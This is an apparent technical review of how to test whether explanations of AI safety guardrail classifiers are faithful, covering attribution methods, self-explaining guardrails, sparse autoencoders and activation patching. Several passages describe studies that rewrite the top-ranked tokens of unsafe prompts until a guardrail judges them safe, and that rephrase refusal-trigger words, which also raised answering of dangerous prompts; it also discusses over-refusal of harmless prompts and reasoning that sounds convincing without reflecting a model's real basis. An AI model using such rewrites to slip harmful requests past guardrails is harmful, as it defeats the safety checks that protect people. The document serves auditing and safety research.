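According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate a faithful explanation. Deletion tests remove words one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the classifier's score at each step. A smaller area under that curve indicates a better explanation.

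In the worked example, occlusion and Shapley values both rank "kill" above "process", so with $k=1$ both get a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of −0.50. The two methods differ by a factor of two on the size of each word's contribution, and tests based on rankings can't settle that disagreement.

The design of these tests can also favour one method. Occlusion picks the word whose deletion lowers the score most, so if a test deletes words the same way, no other method can beat occlusion on comprehensiveness at $k=1$.

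Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers calculate them differently. Delaunay averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses five steps from 10% to 50%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's decision flips, regardless of the size of the change.

### The trouble with masked texts

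Bastings and Filippova's objection, that a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, applies to these tests as well as to the methods. A prompt injection classifier might even score such a fragment higher than the full text, since some real attacks use scrambled text.

Zhao and Aletras proposed a gentler test, which Zhao and Shan later adapted to models that generate text. As Huang and Chan describe it, the test scales each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and uses it as a probability. In the sufficiency version, a word with an attribution of 0.8 keeps its input vector 80% of the time and has it replaced by zeros otherwise. In the comprehensiveness version, the same word keeps its vector 20% of the time. Both versions measure the change in the model's output relative to the change when every vector is zero.

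Huang and Chan found that this test rewards methods for giving high scores to many words. On long film reviews, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random attributions got a sufficiency score of 0.132, against 0.089 for integrated gradients, although they contain no information about the model. (In these normalised versions, higher is better on both tests.)

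Their correction raises all of a method's attributions to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

If two words have attributions of 0.81 and 0.25, for example, the average is 0.53. Raising both attributions to the power $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. After this adjustment, every method keeps the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

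This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some of its vectors set to zero may still differ from anything a person would write.

### Results on decoder models

The table shows how some other methods did on the corrected tests from the previous section, averaged over the five datasets. Value zeroing, a relative of occlusion, blanks out a word's representation inside the model.

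| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Huang and Chan's method | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

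Every method beats random attributions on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, the results with Mistral are barely different from chance, and integrated gradients score the same as random attributions to three decimal places.

The results on SST2, a sentiment classification dataset, are more discouraging for guardrails, which also classify text. On comprehensiveness, random attributions beat every established method with both models, and with Mistral they also beat Huang and Chan's own. Across the datasets, most methods did better than random only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words badly.

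Pramanik and colleagues report a clear advantage for their own method, HETA, on a different kind of test. They joined part of an irrelevant story to a science passage that answers a question, and subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so the story got more weight than the evidence. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But HETA's attributions are never negative, and Pramanik and colleagues say they scale the total to 1, so the score should not exceed 1. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are weak evidence for HETA.

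Delaunay took a more promising approach by choosing in advance which words should determine the decision, so the auditor doesn't have to ask human annotators which words matter. The audit covers five decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. In 86 cases, Delaunay instructed a model to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When any one of two or three code words was enough, SHAP recovered 89.3% to 100% of the interactions between pairs of them when applied to the logit, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% when applied to the probability. A rule stated in the instructions may be easier to trace than one a classifier learned in training, but an attribution method that fails even this test is unlikely to be useful to an auditor.

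### Words that trigger needless refusals

The "kill a process" problem also affects language models that refuse requests without a separate guardrail. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?", and 240 dangerous ones for comparison. They marked the words in each prompt that they expected to cause a refusal, then checked whether three attribution methods, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, found the same words. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and feature ablation 0.71.

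These figures measure plausibility, because the marked words are people's guesses about what the model reacts to. If the model refused the inbox question because of its phrasing, an attribution method that correctly identified the phrasing would score lower for not choosing "destroy".

Yuan and colleagues then tried to reduce refusals in four Llama models by using the words that SHAP had found. They told the model to ignore the words, had a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them, or reduced the model's attention to them. All three methods made every model answer more of the harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, rephrasing raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 91.6% to 98.7%, and the share of dangerous ones from 68.5% to 70.0%. The increase for dangerous prompts was sometimes much larger. Reducing attention in Llama 2 13B raised the share of harmless prompts answered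 from 86.8% to 96.4%, but also raised the share of dangerous ones from 28.5% to 44.0%.

This suggests that the words SHAP found do influence refusals. But the researchers didn't treat other words the same way as a control, so the comparison can't show that SHAP found the most important ones. Rephrasing is especially hard to interpret because it can change much more than the trigger words.

### Has anyone tested this on guardrails?

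A limited search of papers up to late 2026 found no direct faithfulness test of SHAP, LIME, occlusion or gradient methods on Llama Guard, Prompt Guard or another widely used guardrail. (The next section covers a research guardrail whose developers used LIME and SHAP as baselines.)

The closest thing to an alternative is an experiment in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). Its guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first with the text labeled unsafe and then with it labeled safe. The difference between the two results is the safety score. To find the words behind a decision, the researchers masked one token at a time and recomputed the score. This is still occlusion, but the objection that masked text is unlike a model's training data has less force here because LLaDA-Guard was trained to reconstruct masked text.

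They then replaced the highest-ranked tokens of unsafe prompts with safer ones until another guardrail, Qwen3Guard 8B, judged the prompt safe or they had used up a fixed budget of replacements. LLaDA-Guard turned "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into a request about understanding the concept of the universe. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with tokens ranked by the attention weights of various guardrails:

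| How the tokens were ranked | Made safe, smallest budget | Made safe, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, attention | 12.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, attention | 14.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard, occlusion | 37.6% | 60.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same guardrail and differ only in the ranking. With the smallest budget, occlusion made nearly twice as many prompts safe as attention did. This result agrees with the earlier evidence against attention weights.

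But Qwen3Guard judged every rewrite, so only the Qwen3Guard row tests whether a guardrail's top-ranked tokens mattered to its own decisions. The researchers ranked that row's tokens by attention and did not try occlusion. They also included no randomly chosen tokens for comparison, so part of every success rate may simply come from having a model rewrite an unsafe prompt to make it safe.

*TRACE* (2026) instead tests plausibility, by comparing the evidence that 18 guardrail models give for their decisions with evidence marked as correct in the benchmark. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces an assistant's unsafe behaviour back to earlier user messages, but doesn't explain a guardrail's score. Delaunay tested the five decision models as prompt injection filters and used SHAP to locate the attack wording, but the five models are general-purpose.

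Testing Llama Guard directly would take little computing time. In Delaunay's audit, scoring the 512 texts for one SHAP explanation took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models. It took about 15 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter language model that returned a single-token answer, much as Llama Guard does. When the same model had to write out a structured answer or its reasoning first, an explanation took 4 to 41 minutes.

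## Can a guardrail explain its own decisions?

Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a classifier from the outside by running it many extra times. Some newer guardrails produce an explanation along with the verdict, either by marking the words that make a prompt unsafe or by writing out reasons in sentences. These explanations are easy to read, but developers have mostly trained the guardrails to produce explanations that resemble text written by a language model. This training tends to make the explanations plausible, whether or not they match what the guardrail relied on.

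### Marking the unsafe words

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu introduce LEG, an encoder guardrail with two output layers, or heads. The prompt head scores the attention-weighted average of the token vectors, and the word head marks each word as safe or unsafe.

Both heads use the same vectors, but each has its own weights, so they can disagree about which words matter. Suppose that two words in a prompt each get an attention weight of 0.5, the prompt head's weights are (1, 0) and the word head's are (0, 1). All the numbers are invented:

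| Word | Vector | Contribution to the prompt's logit | Word head's logit | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | (0.5, 3) | 0.25 | 3 | unsafe |
| untraceable | (4, −1) | 2.00 | −1 | safe |

The vector for "untraceable" adds eight times as much to the prompt's logit as the vector for "poison", but LEG would mark only "poison". Training both heads on a shared encoder probably makes such mismatches less common, but they can still occur.

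The datasets that Islam and Surdeanu used did not show which words made a prompt unsafe, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark them. Because language models tend to go along with leading questions, the researchers asked it both why each prompt was considered safe and why it was considered unsafe. They kept only the words it listed both times, and only if it gave the correct verdict both times. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", they kept "hack" and "steal personal data" but dropped "account", which was on only one of the lists.

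About two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public datasets of safe and unsafe prompts, passed this check. LEG learned only the overall label from the rest, where a leading question had misled GPT-4o-mini. The word marks therefore probably under-represent ambiguous prompts, for which an explanation would be most useful.

The training loss also gives extra weight to words with a bad reputation. If a token appears in $c_s$ safe and $c_u$ unsafe contexts in the training data, its polarisation is

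$$\delta=\frac{|c_s-c_u|}{c_s+c_u}$$

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A token with 90 unsafe and 10 safe uses has a δ of 0.8, and a mistake on it can count up to 1.8 times as much as usual. This applies only when the token's label matches its more common use, so "kill" gets extra weight in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?". The effect on the marks seems small. For the base model on AEGIS2.0, removing this weighting and a related term changed the word F1 from 76.4 to 77.3. (F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100 here and below, unless a figure is a decimal.)

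### Agreement with GPT-4o-mini

These are the scores for marking unsafe words on AEGIS2.0, with base-sized models trained on the same dataset:

| Source of the marks | F1 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 31.18 |
| SHAP | 41.07 |
| A classifier trained only to mark words | 64.06 |
| LEG | 76.95 |

LEG had learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's marks on the training prompts, and GPT-4o-mini marked the test prompts in the same way. LIME and SHAP were used to find whatever affected the score of a separate prompt classifier, so a faithful attribution could score badly, as in Yuan and colleagues' test of trigger words. This weakens Islam and Surdeanu's argument, based on LEG's lead, that methods applied after training explain decisions less well.

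The problem is clearest in the third row, where a classifier that only marks words beats SHAP by 23 points, even though it never judges a prompt and so has no decision to explain. The test measures how well a model predicts GPT-4o-mini's marks, which is a kind of plausibility.

LEG looks weaker when judged against human marks. One person marked 50 prompts from each of three test sets, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.44 to 0.55. They often disagreed only about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". On the AEGIS2.0 prompts, LEG's F1 against the human marks was 60.3, compared with 53.3 for GPT-4o-mini when asked directly. The paper has no LIME or SHAP scores on these prompts.

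### Masking the marked words

Islam and Surdeanu also tested whether LEG's explanations are faithful. They ranked the words that LEG had marked unsafe by its confidence in each mark, masked the highest-ranked ones and ran LEG on the prompt again. On AEGIS2.0, the base model's F1 for whole prompts fell from 86.5 to 66.67 with one word masked, 52.02 with two and 40.44 with three. They conclude that LEG's decisions rely on the marked words and that the explanations are therefore faithful.

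Removing an unsafe word can make a prompt safe. Without "poison", "How do I poison my neighbour?" could be a question about inviting or thanking the neighbour. The test still counts "safe" as a mistake, so even a classifier with perfect judgement would lose F1. A large drop in F1 shows that the marked words matter to the prompt's meaning, but the same would be expected of any sensible list of dangerous words.

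The minimum control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen words. If masking one random word lowered F1 from 86.5 to 85, LEG's choice of words would account for most of the 20-point drop, but it would account for very little if F1 fell to 70. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this control, and the researchers did not mask the words that LIME and SHAP chose either.

A stricter control would mask the words chosen by the classifier that only marks words, which has no connection to LEG's prompt head. If this lowered LEG's F1 just as much, the test could not distinguish LEG's own explanation from another model's accurate prediction. An auditor could also reword the prompt while keeping it harmful, for example by replacing "poison" with "slip arsenic to". A large fall in the score would be good evidence that LEG had relied on the original word.

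The drop is much smaller on WildGuardMix. With the base model trained and tested on that dataset, masking three words lowered F1 from 87.09 to 76.99. Many of the dataset's prompts probably contain evidence of harm beyond the few marked words.

### Reasons before the verdict

Guardrails that give reasons for their decisions are usually trained on reasons written by a larger model. GuardReasoner (2025) was trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and writes its own reasoning before its verdict. ThinkGuard (2025) was trained on critiques meant to make its decisions more cautious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can also reason before it applies a policy written by its user.

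In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object that developers often give a larger model the correct label and ask it for a justification. The guardrail then learns to justify a conclusion that someone else has already reached. They also point out that developers of reasoning guardrails have generally not tested whether the reasons are faithful. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu have an interest in making these criticisms because they developed a competing system.

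ARBITER, a guardrail built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, writes the best argument that a prompt is safe, the best argument that it is unsafe, and a deliberation that compares the two. It then gives a verdict and lists the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the reasons used to train ARBITER, without seeing the correct labels. It used at most 24 tokens for each argument and 40 for the deliberation.

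The researchers then attached the correct verdict to each text. The untrained model must sometimes have argued for the wrong side, so some of ARBITER's training examples paired a deliberation supporting one verdict with the opposite verdict. An extra term in the loss pushes the deliberation towards the correct side but doesn't guarantee agreement.

Two annotators read ARBITER's deliberations on 200 AEGIS2.0 prompts, half of them safe. The deliberation agreed with the final verdict in only about 85% of cases. In the rest, it either favoured the opposite verdict or reached no clear conclusion.

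### Reasons after the verdict

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so users don't have to wait for the explanation. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026, *YuFeng-XGuard*) trained it on 2.8 million examples in which the first token names a category, such as "mc" for malicious code or "sec" for safe, and an explanation follows. The probability of the first token serves as a confidence score. A system can stop after that token and generate the explanation only if a reviewer asks for it.

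In one of the researchers' examples, an online shop has added a rule against prohibited goods, including "wildlife and hunting tools". A user asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. YuFeng-XGuard assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67, above the 0.5 threshold they use for prompts. It then generates an explanation that selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife protection laws and that the request mentions no legal safeguards.

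Lin and colleagues describe such explanations as exposing the model's internal reasoning, but the order of events doesn't support this. For a text $X$, the model generates a category $c$ and an explanation $e$ with probability

$$P(c,e\mid X)=P(c\mid X)\,P(e\mid c,X)$$

The explanation appears only in the second factor, so it can't affect the category, though the category can affect it. The researchers argue that learning both together steers the model towards categories it can justify. This is possible, since both outputs depend on the same parameters, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations are faithful.

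Alibaba's researchers compared models that give the verdict first with models that give the reason first, training both on two million of the examples. After ordinary training, verdict-first scored 0.2 to 2.3 F1 points higher on all eight groups of tests. After they added reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and penalised badly formatted output, reason-first was ahead on six of the eight, and its F1 on multilingual prompts rose from 74.2 to 79.3. The order therefore affects verdicts, but the rewards depended only on labels and format, so they did not directly reward reasons that matched the model's actual grounds. Alibaba released the verdict-first version without reinforcement learning because it is faster and simpler.

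LR-Guard goes further and replaces the written reasons with vectors. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) added 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. The model processes them in one pass and outputs a verdict. On request, a second set of weights, trained jointly with those that produce the verdict, turns the stored vectors into written reasons.

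That second set of weights was trained to reproduce another model's reasoning, the text ARBITER had written about the same prompts. The main measure of its quality is also similarity to ARBITER's text, which was between 0.83 and 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. One annotator found that all three parts kept ARBITER's meaning in 72 of 100 cases. The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own verdict in 85 of the 100. ARBITER's deliberations agreed with its verdicts at about the same rate, on different prompts, even though ARBITER writes them before deciding.

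### Accuracy and cost

The table gives F1 for judging whole prompts on three datasets. LEG, ARBITER and LR-Guard have an advantage because each of their scores comes from a version trained on the dataset it was tested on. Lin and colleagues tested YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and gave gpt-oss-safeguard their own labelling rules as its policy.

| Guardrail | Order of explanation and verdict | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
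|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, 304 million parameters | Marked words alongside the verdict | 87.5 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | Reasons first | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | Reasons first | 82.2 | 85.9 | 71.0 |
| ARBITER, 8 billion | Reasons first | 87.2 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | Verdict first | 86.4 | 86.6 | 71.1 |
| LR-Guard, 8 billion | Verdict first, reasons on request | 88.0 | 88.9 | 83.7 |

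On the first two datasets, LEG comes within two points of the best result with a small fraction of the parameters. On ToxicChat, only ARBITER and LR-Guard score higher than LEG, and it isn't clear that reasoning is the cause. When Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER's base model with an ordinary loss, adding the two cases and the deliberation lowered F1 in eight of nine combinations of training and test data. With a new loss that keeps the long reasons from outweighing the short verdict, ARBITER beat the version without reasons in eight of nine. But that version still used the ordinary loss, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the new loss.

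The systems differ more clearly in speed. On an H100 graphics processor, with one prompt at a time, the large LEG model took 0.015 seconds per prompt and ARBITER took 9.8. LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds to give its verdict and list of phrases, and 2.8 seconds when it also wrote out its reasons. Since LR-Guard wrote much the same kind of text in about 2.3 seconds, part of ARBITER's delay may come from the way its code runs. Running prompts in batches of 50 cut ARBITER's time to 0.66 seconds per prompt and LR-Guard's, without reasons, to 0.06. Shorter reasons also reduce the delay. Islam and colleagues cite Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), who found that unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guardrail's response time and one-sentence reasoning added 35%.

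### Did the written reason cause the verdict?

A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it, but it could still be accurate if the internal features that produced the verdict also shaped the reason. An auditor could test this on YuFeng-XGuard, which Alibaba has released openly, by replacing the category in the first token with a different one and letting the model continue. If the model explained the substituted verdict as fluently as its own, a convincing explanation would be poor evidence that the verdict was right.

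Reasons written before the verdict can influence it. When Lin and colleagues gave the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B new rules for an online shop, it caught 32% of violations when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned first. But this doesn't show that the model followed its written reasoning, because the extra tokens also give it more computation. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's reasoning can sound convincing without reflecting the real basis of its answer.

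The most direct way to test whether a guardrail's written reason affects its verdict is to edit the reason and leave the prompt unchanged. Suppose an auditor takes 100 blocked prompts and replaces each reason with an argument that the prompt is safe. If 90 verdicts change, the reason has a strong influence, whereas if only five change, the model mostly reached its verdicts without it. Deleting the reason is a weaker test, because a model trained always to write one may behave oddly when it is missing. ARBITER would be well suited to the editing test because it generates the deliberation and the verdict in separate steps.

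Islam and colleagues instead tested the phrases that ARBITER lists after its verdict. They deleted these phrases from unsafe prompts that ARBITER had classified correctly, then had it classify the prompts again. For the AEGIS2.0 model on its own dataset, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.54 with one phrase deleted and to 0.19 with all of them deleted. For the corresponding model on WildGuardMix, the average was still 0.56 with all the listed phrases deleted.

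This test has the same weaknesses as LEG's. Deleting the phrases can make a prompt safe, and there is no comparison with random phrases. The test also can't show whether the deliberation mattered, because ARBITER wrote a new one each time.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the internal vectors at LR-Guard's 32 special tokens influence its verdict by replacing them with vectors from another prompt of similar length. Vectors from a prompt with the same label raised the average probability of the correct verdict, and vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The vectors therefore influence the verdict, but the researchers did not check whether the reconstructed text changed with them. If replacing the vectors changed the verdict but the text still supported the old one, the text would not be a faithful account of the decision.

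### What a reviewer can do with a written reason

A reviewer handling an appeal has to decide whether a block was correct under the policy. Even an unfaithful reason can help with this, because it gives people a specific claim to check. The seller of the mousetrap could answer that the rule covers hunting tools, not household pest control, and that it doesn't require a request to mention legal safeguards. If the only reason given were "prohibited goods", the seller would have much less to dispute.

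An engineer who wants to fix the classifier needs the actual cause of the mistake, but can still use the written reason to choose which words to test first. Here, the engineer could replace "weasels" with "mice" and check whether the classifier still blocks the request.

A fluent explanation can also mislead a reviewer. The graduate students in Pruthi and colleagues' study trusted misleading heat maps almost as much as ordinary ones, and a written argument for the guardrail's verdict may well be more persuasive than shaded words. Reviewers could reduce this risk by judging the prompt before they read the explanation. They should also see the confidence score, since the explanation of the mousetrap decision gives little sign that the model gave its category a probability of only 0.67.

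Contradictions between the reason and the verdict may help reviewers decide which cases to check first. The annotators found that ARBITER's deliberations reached the correct conclusion in about 80% of the 200 cases. Suppose its verdicts were correct in 86%, as on the full AEGIS2.0 test set, and every deliberation supported one verdict. Then about 9 of the 30 verdicts that contradicted the deliberation would have been wrong (30%), compared with 19 of the other 170 (11%). In the remaining 21 contradictory cases, the verdict would have been right and the deliberation wrong, so the verdict must often have depended on something the written reasons left out.

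## What can be read or proved from the classifier's internal representations?

An auditor who has a classifier's weights can examine the numbers that produce a verdict. The last step computes the logit as a weighted sum, so the auditor can calculate exactly how much each entry of the vector $h$ contributes. In the first section's example, with $h=(1.5,-0.5)$, $w=(2,1)$ and $b=-1$, the first entry contributes 3 and the second −0.5.

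A single entry rarely has a plain meaning. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A network packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has entries, so the concepts get overlapping directions and each entry helps represent many concepts. How the logit is split between entries also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate $h$ and $w$ together until the first axis points along $w$, the logit stays the same, but the first entry now contributes all 2.5 and the second contributes nothing.

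### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Fang and colleagues use this version:

$$a=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each $d_j$ is a feature's direction, and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

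Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives every feature a contribution:

$$z=b+w\cdot b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot(h-\hat h)$$

The last term belongs to whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose that $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and two features are active in the example:

| Part of $h$ | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A: activation 1.0, direction (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) | 2.0 |
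| Feature B: activation 0.5, direction (0.6, −0.8) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| Constant $b$ | | −1.0 |
| Total | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 |

The squared error of the reconstruction is only 2% of the squared length of $h$. But removing the error term would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.77, so at a threshold of 0.8 the decision depends on the error term, which has no label.

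This sum is exact only for the vector that enters the linear head. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier layer, its features pass through further attention and feed-forward steps, so their contributions must be estimated, for example with gradients.

### New classifiers built on features

Researchers often use sparse autoencoder features to build a new classifier instead of breaking down an existing guardrail's score. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a linear probe on features from 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. It divides each feature's activation $a_f$ by its typical size $\sigma_f$, and a training penalty pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. A feature with weight $w_f$ then contributes $w_f a_f/\sigma_f$ to the logit. These contributions are exact, but they explain the probe's decisions rather than those of an existing guardrail.

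Fang and colleagues came closer to a real guardrail by applying a sparse autoencoder to Qwen3Guard 8B. They took the highest activation of each feature in a text and compared harmful texts with harmless ones:

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

A feature that averages 3 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, gets $s_j=1$. The method keeps about 32 features with the highest $s_j$ and scores each token by summing $s_j$ times activation over those features.

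The resulting classifier, NExT-Guard, had an average F1 of 90.8 on three sets of prompts, against 84.4 for Qwen3Guard itself. On three sets of responses, it averaged 84.3 against 77.7, but its lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard scored higher on the other two.

These features separate harmful from harmless text, but Qwen3Guard may not use them for its own verdict. The weights $s_j$ come from comparing averages and don't depend on Qwen3Guard's output layer. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no guardrail training, where F1 was between 80 and 85 with features from the middle or late layers. An auditor who reads NExT-Guard's features may therefore learn what a language model represents about harm in general.

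### Accuracy and reliability

If sparse autoencoder features matched the concepts a model uses, a probe built on them should do at least as well as one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary probes alone and then from ordinary and feature-based probes together. They picked a feature-based probe for 14 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them also brought no average gain when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example through translation or changed names, feature-based probes often did worse than ordinary logistic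 regression.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders also did worse than linear probes at a task much like a guardrail's, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly for this reason, the team gave its basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that testing every task at the same layer may be unfair to sparse autoencoders, and that such results matter little to someone who uses the features only to discover what a model represents. An auditor looking for unexpected influences on a score is in roughly that position. But accuracy was one of the few ways to check the features against something outside the method, so the poor results leave auditors with less reason to trust the features' labels.

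The feature labels also have problems. *ConceptGuard* (2025) looked for features of jailbreak prompts and found that most features almost never activated. Of the 134 with rich meaning, 131 activated strongly on the same broad category, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", which had a large share of the labelled prompts. An engineer would learn very little from a report that this category's features caused a block. *SAFER* (2025) studied a reward model, which scores answers during the training of a chat model and is closely related to a guardrail. It selected features that differed between preferred and rejected answers, then kept those that GPT-4o rated 5 for relevance to safety. That filter could remove the features an auditor most needs to see, such as one for a missing question mark. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) successfully used features to make chat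 models resist jailbreaks, but concluded that reading single features as mechanistic explanations "remains quite challenging".

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked harmfulness across a target model's layers instead of splitting a vector into features. They learned a "harm direction" for each layer and measured how closely the last token's vector lined up with it. The alignment typically became strong around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. They propose these layer-by-layer records as an audit trail. The records show at which layer information about harm becomes easy to read, but the model could contain that information without using it.

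### Activation patching

An auditor can change an internal component to find out whether it affects a decision. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines activation patching as replacing a component's activation on one input with its value from a run on another input. The method is a variant of causal mediation analysis, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

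Suppose a guardrail gives "kill a person" a logit of 4 and "kill a process" a logit of −2. The auditor runs "kill a person" and stores the output of one attention head. They then run "kill a process", insert the stored output in place of the head's own, and let the rest of the model continue. If the logit rises to 1, the head accounts for half of the difference:

$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{process}}}{z_{\text{person}}-z_{\text{process}}}=\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=0.5$$

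The patch's apparent effect depends on the measure. The scores for the three runs are 0.98, 0.12 and 0.73, so the patch restores 71% of the difference in scores. It flips the decision if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. The result also depends on the choice of the two prompts and the size of the patched component. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice to treat patching as evidence of a causal contribution under one particular setup, not as a complete explanation.

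Patching a single direction, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, can mislead an auditor in a way that patching a whole component does not. For example, a component might output a vector with two entries, of which the rest of the model uses only the second. If the vector is (2, 0) for one prompt and (0, 0) for another, swapping the whole vector doesn't change the score. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the first prompt into the second turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The second entry is now nonzero, so the score changes. The auditor would conclude that the diagonal direction matters to the decision, although the second entry is 0 for both original prompts.

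### Interventions in guardrails themselves

A limited search of papers up to late 2026 found no activation patching study of a released guardrail classifier. The closest study is *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which found that many guardrails treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless, even if the rest of the answer is harmful. The researchers then switched off components of each guardrail to look for the parts responsible.

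Feng and colleagues froze the guardrail's weights and trained an on-off switch for each attention head and feed-forward neuron. The parts left on had to reproduce the guardrail's normal verdicts, and the parts switched off had to reproduce its mistakes when used alone. A penalty kept the second group small. They then removed that group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

Across seven guardrails, the share of harmful answers that the classifier missed because of refusal language fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test set and from 20.4% to 4.1% on another. The average F1 on the first set hardly changed, going from 75.3 to 75.0. Feng and colleagues trained the switches on answers that began with refusal language, but the mistakes also became rarer when it came in the middle or at the end. This is good evidence that the removed parts contribute to the mistake in more than one setting.

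The evidence that they are specific to it is weaker. Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so the altered guardrails flagged more harmful answers in general. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, recall rose from 64% to 77% but F1 fell from 66.8 to 65.3, which implies that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. Part of its improvement could come from labeling more answers "unsafe" overall. WildGuard, another open guardrail, is a more convincing case because its failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while its precision fell only from about 87% to 81%.

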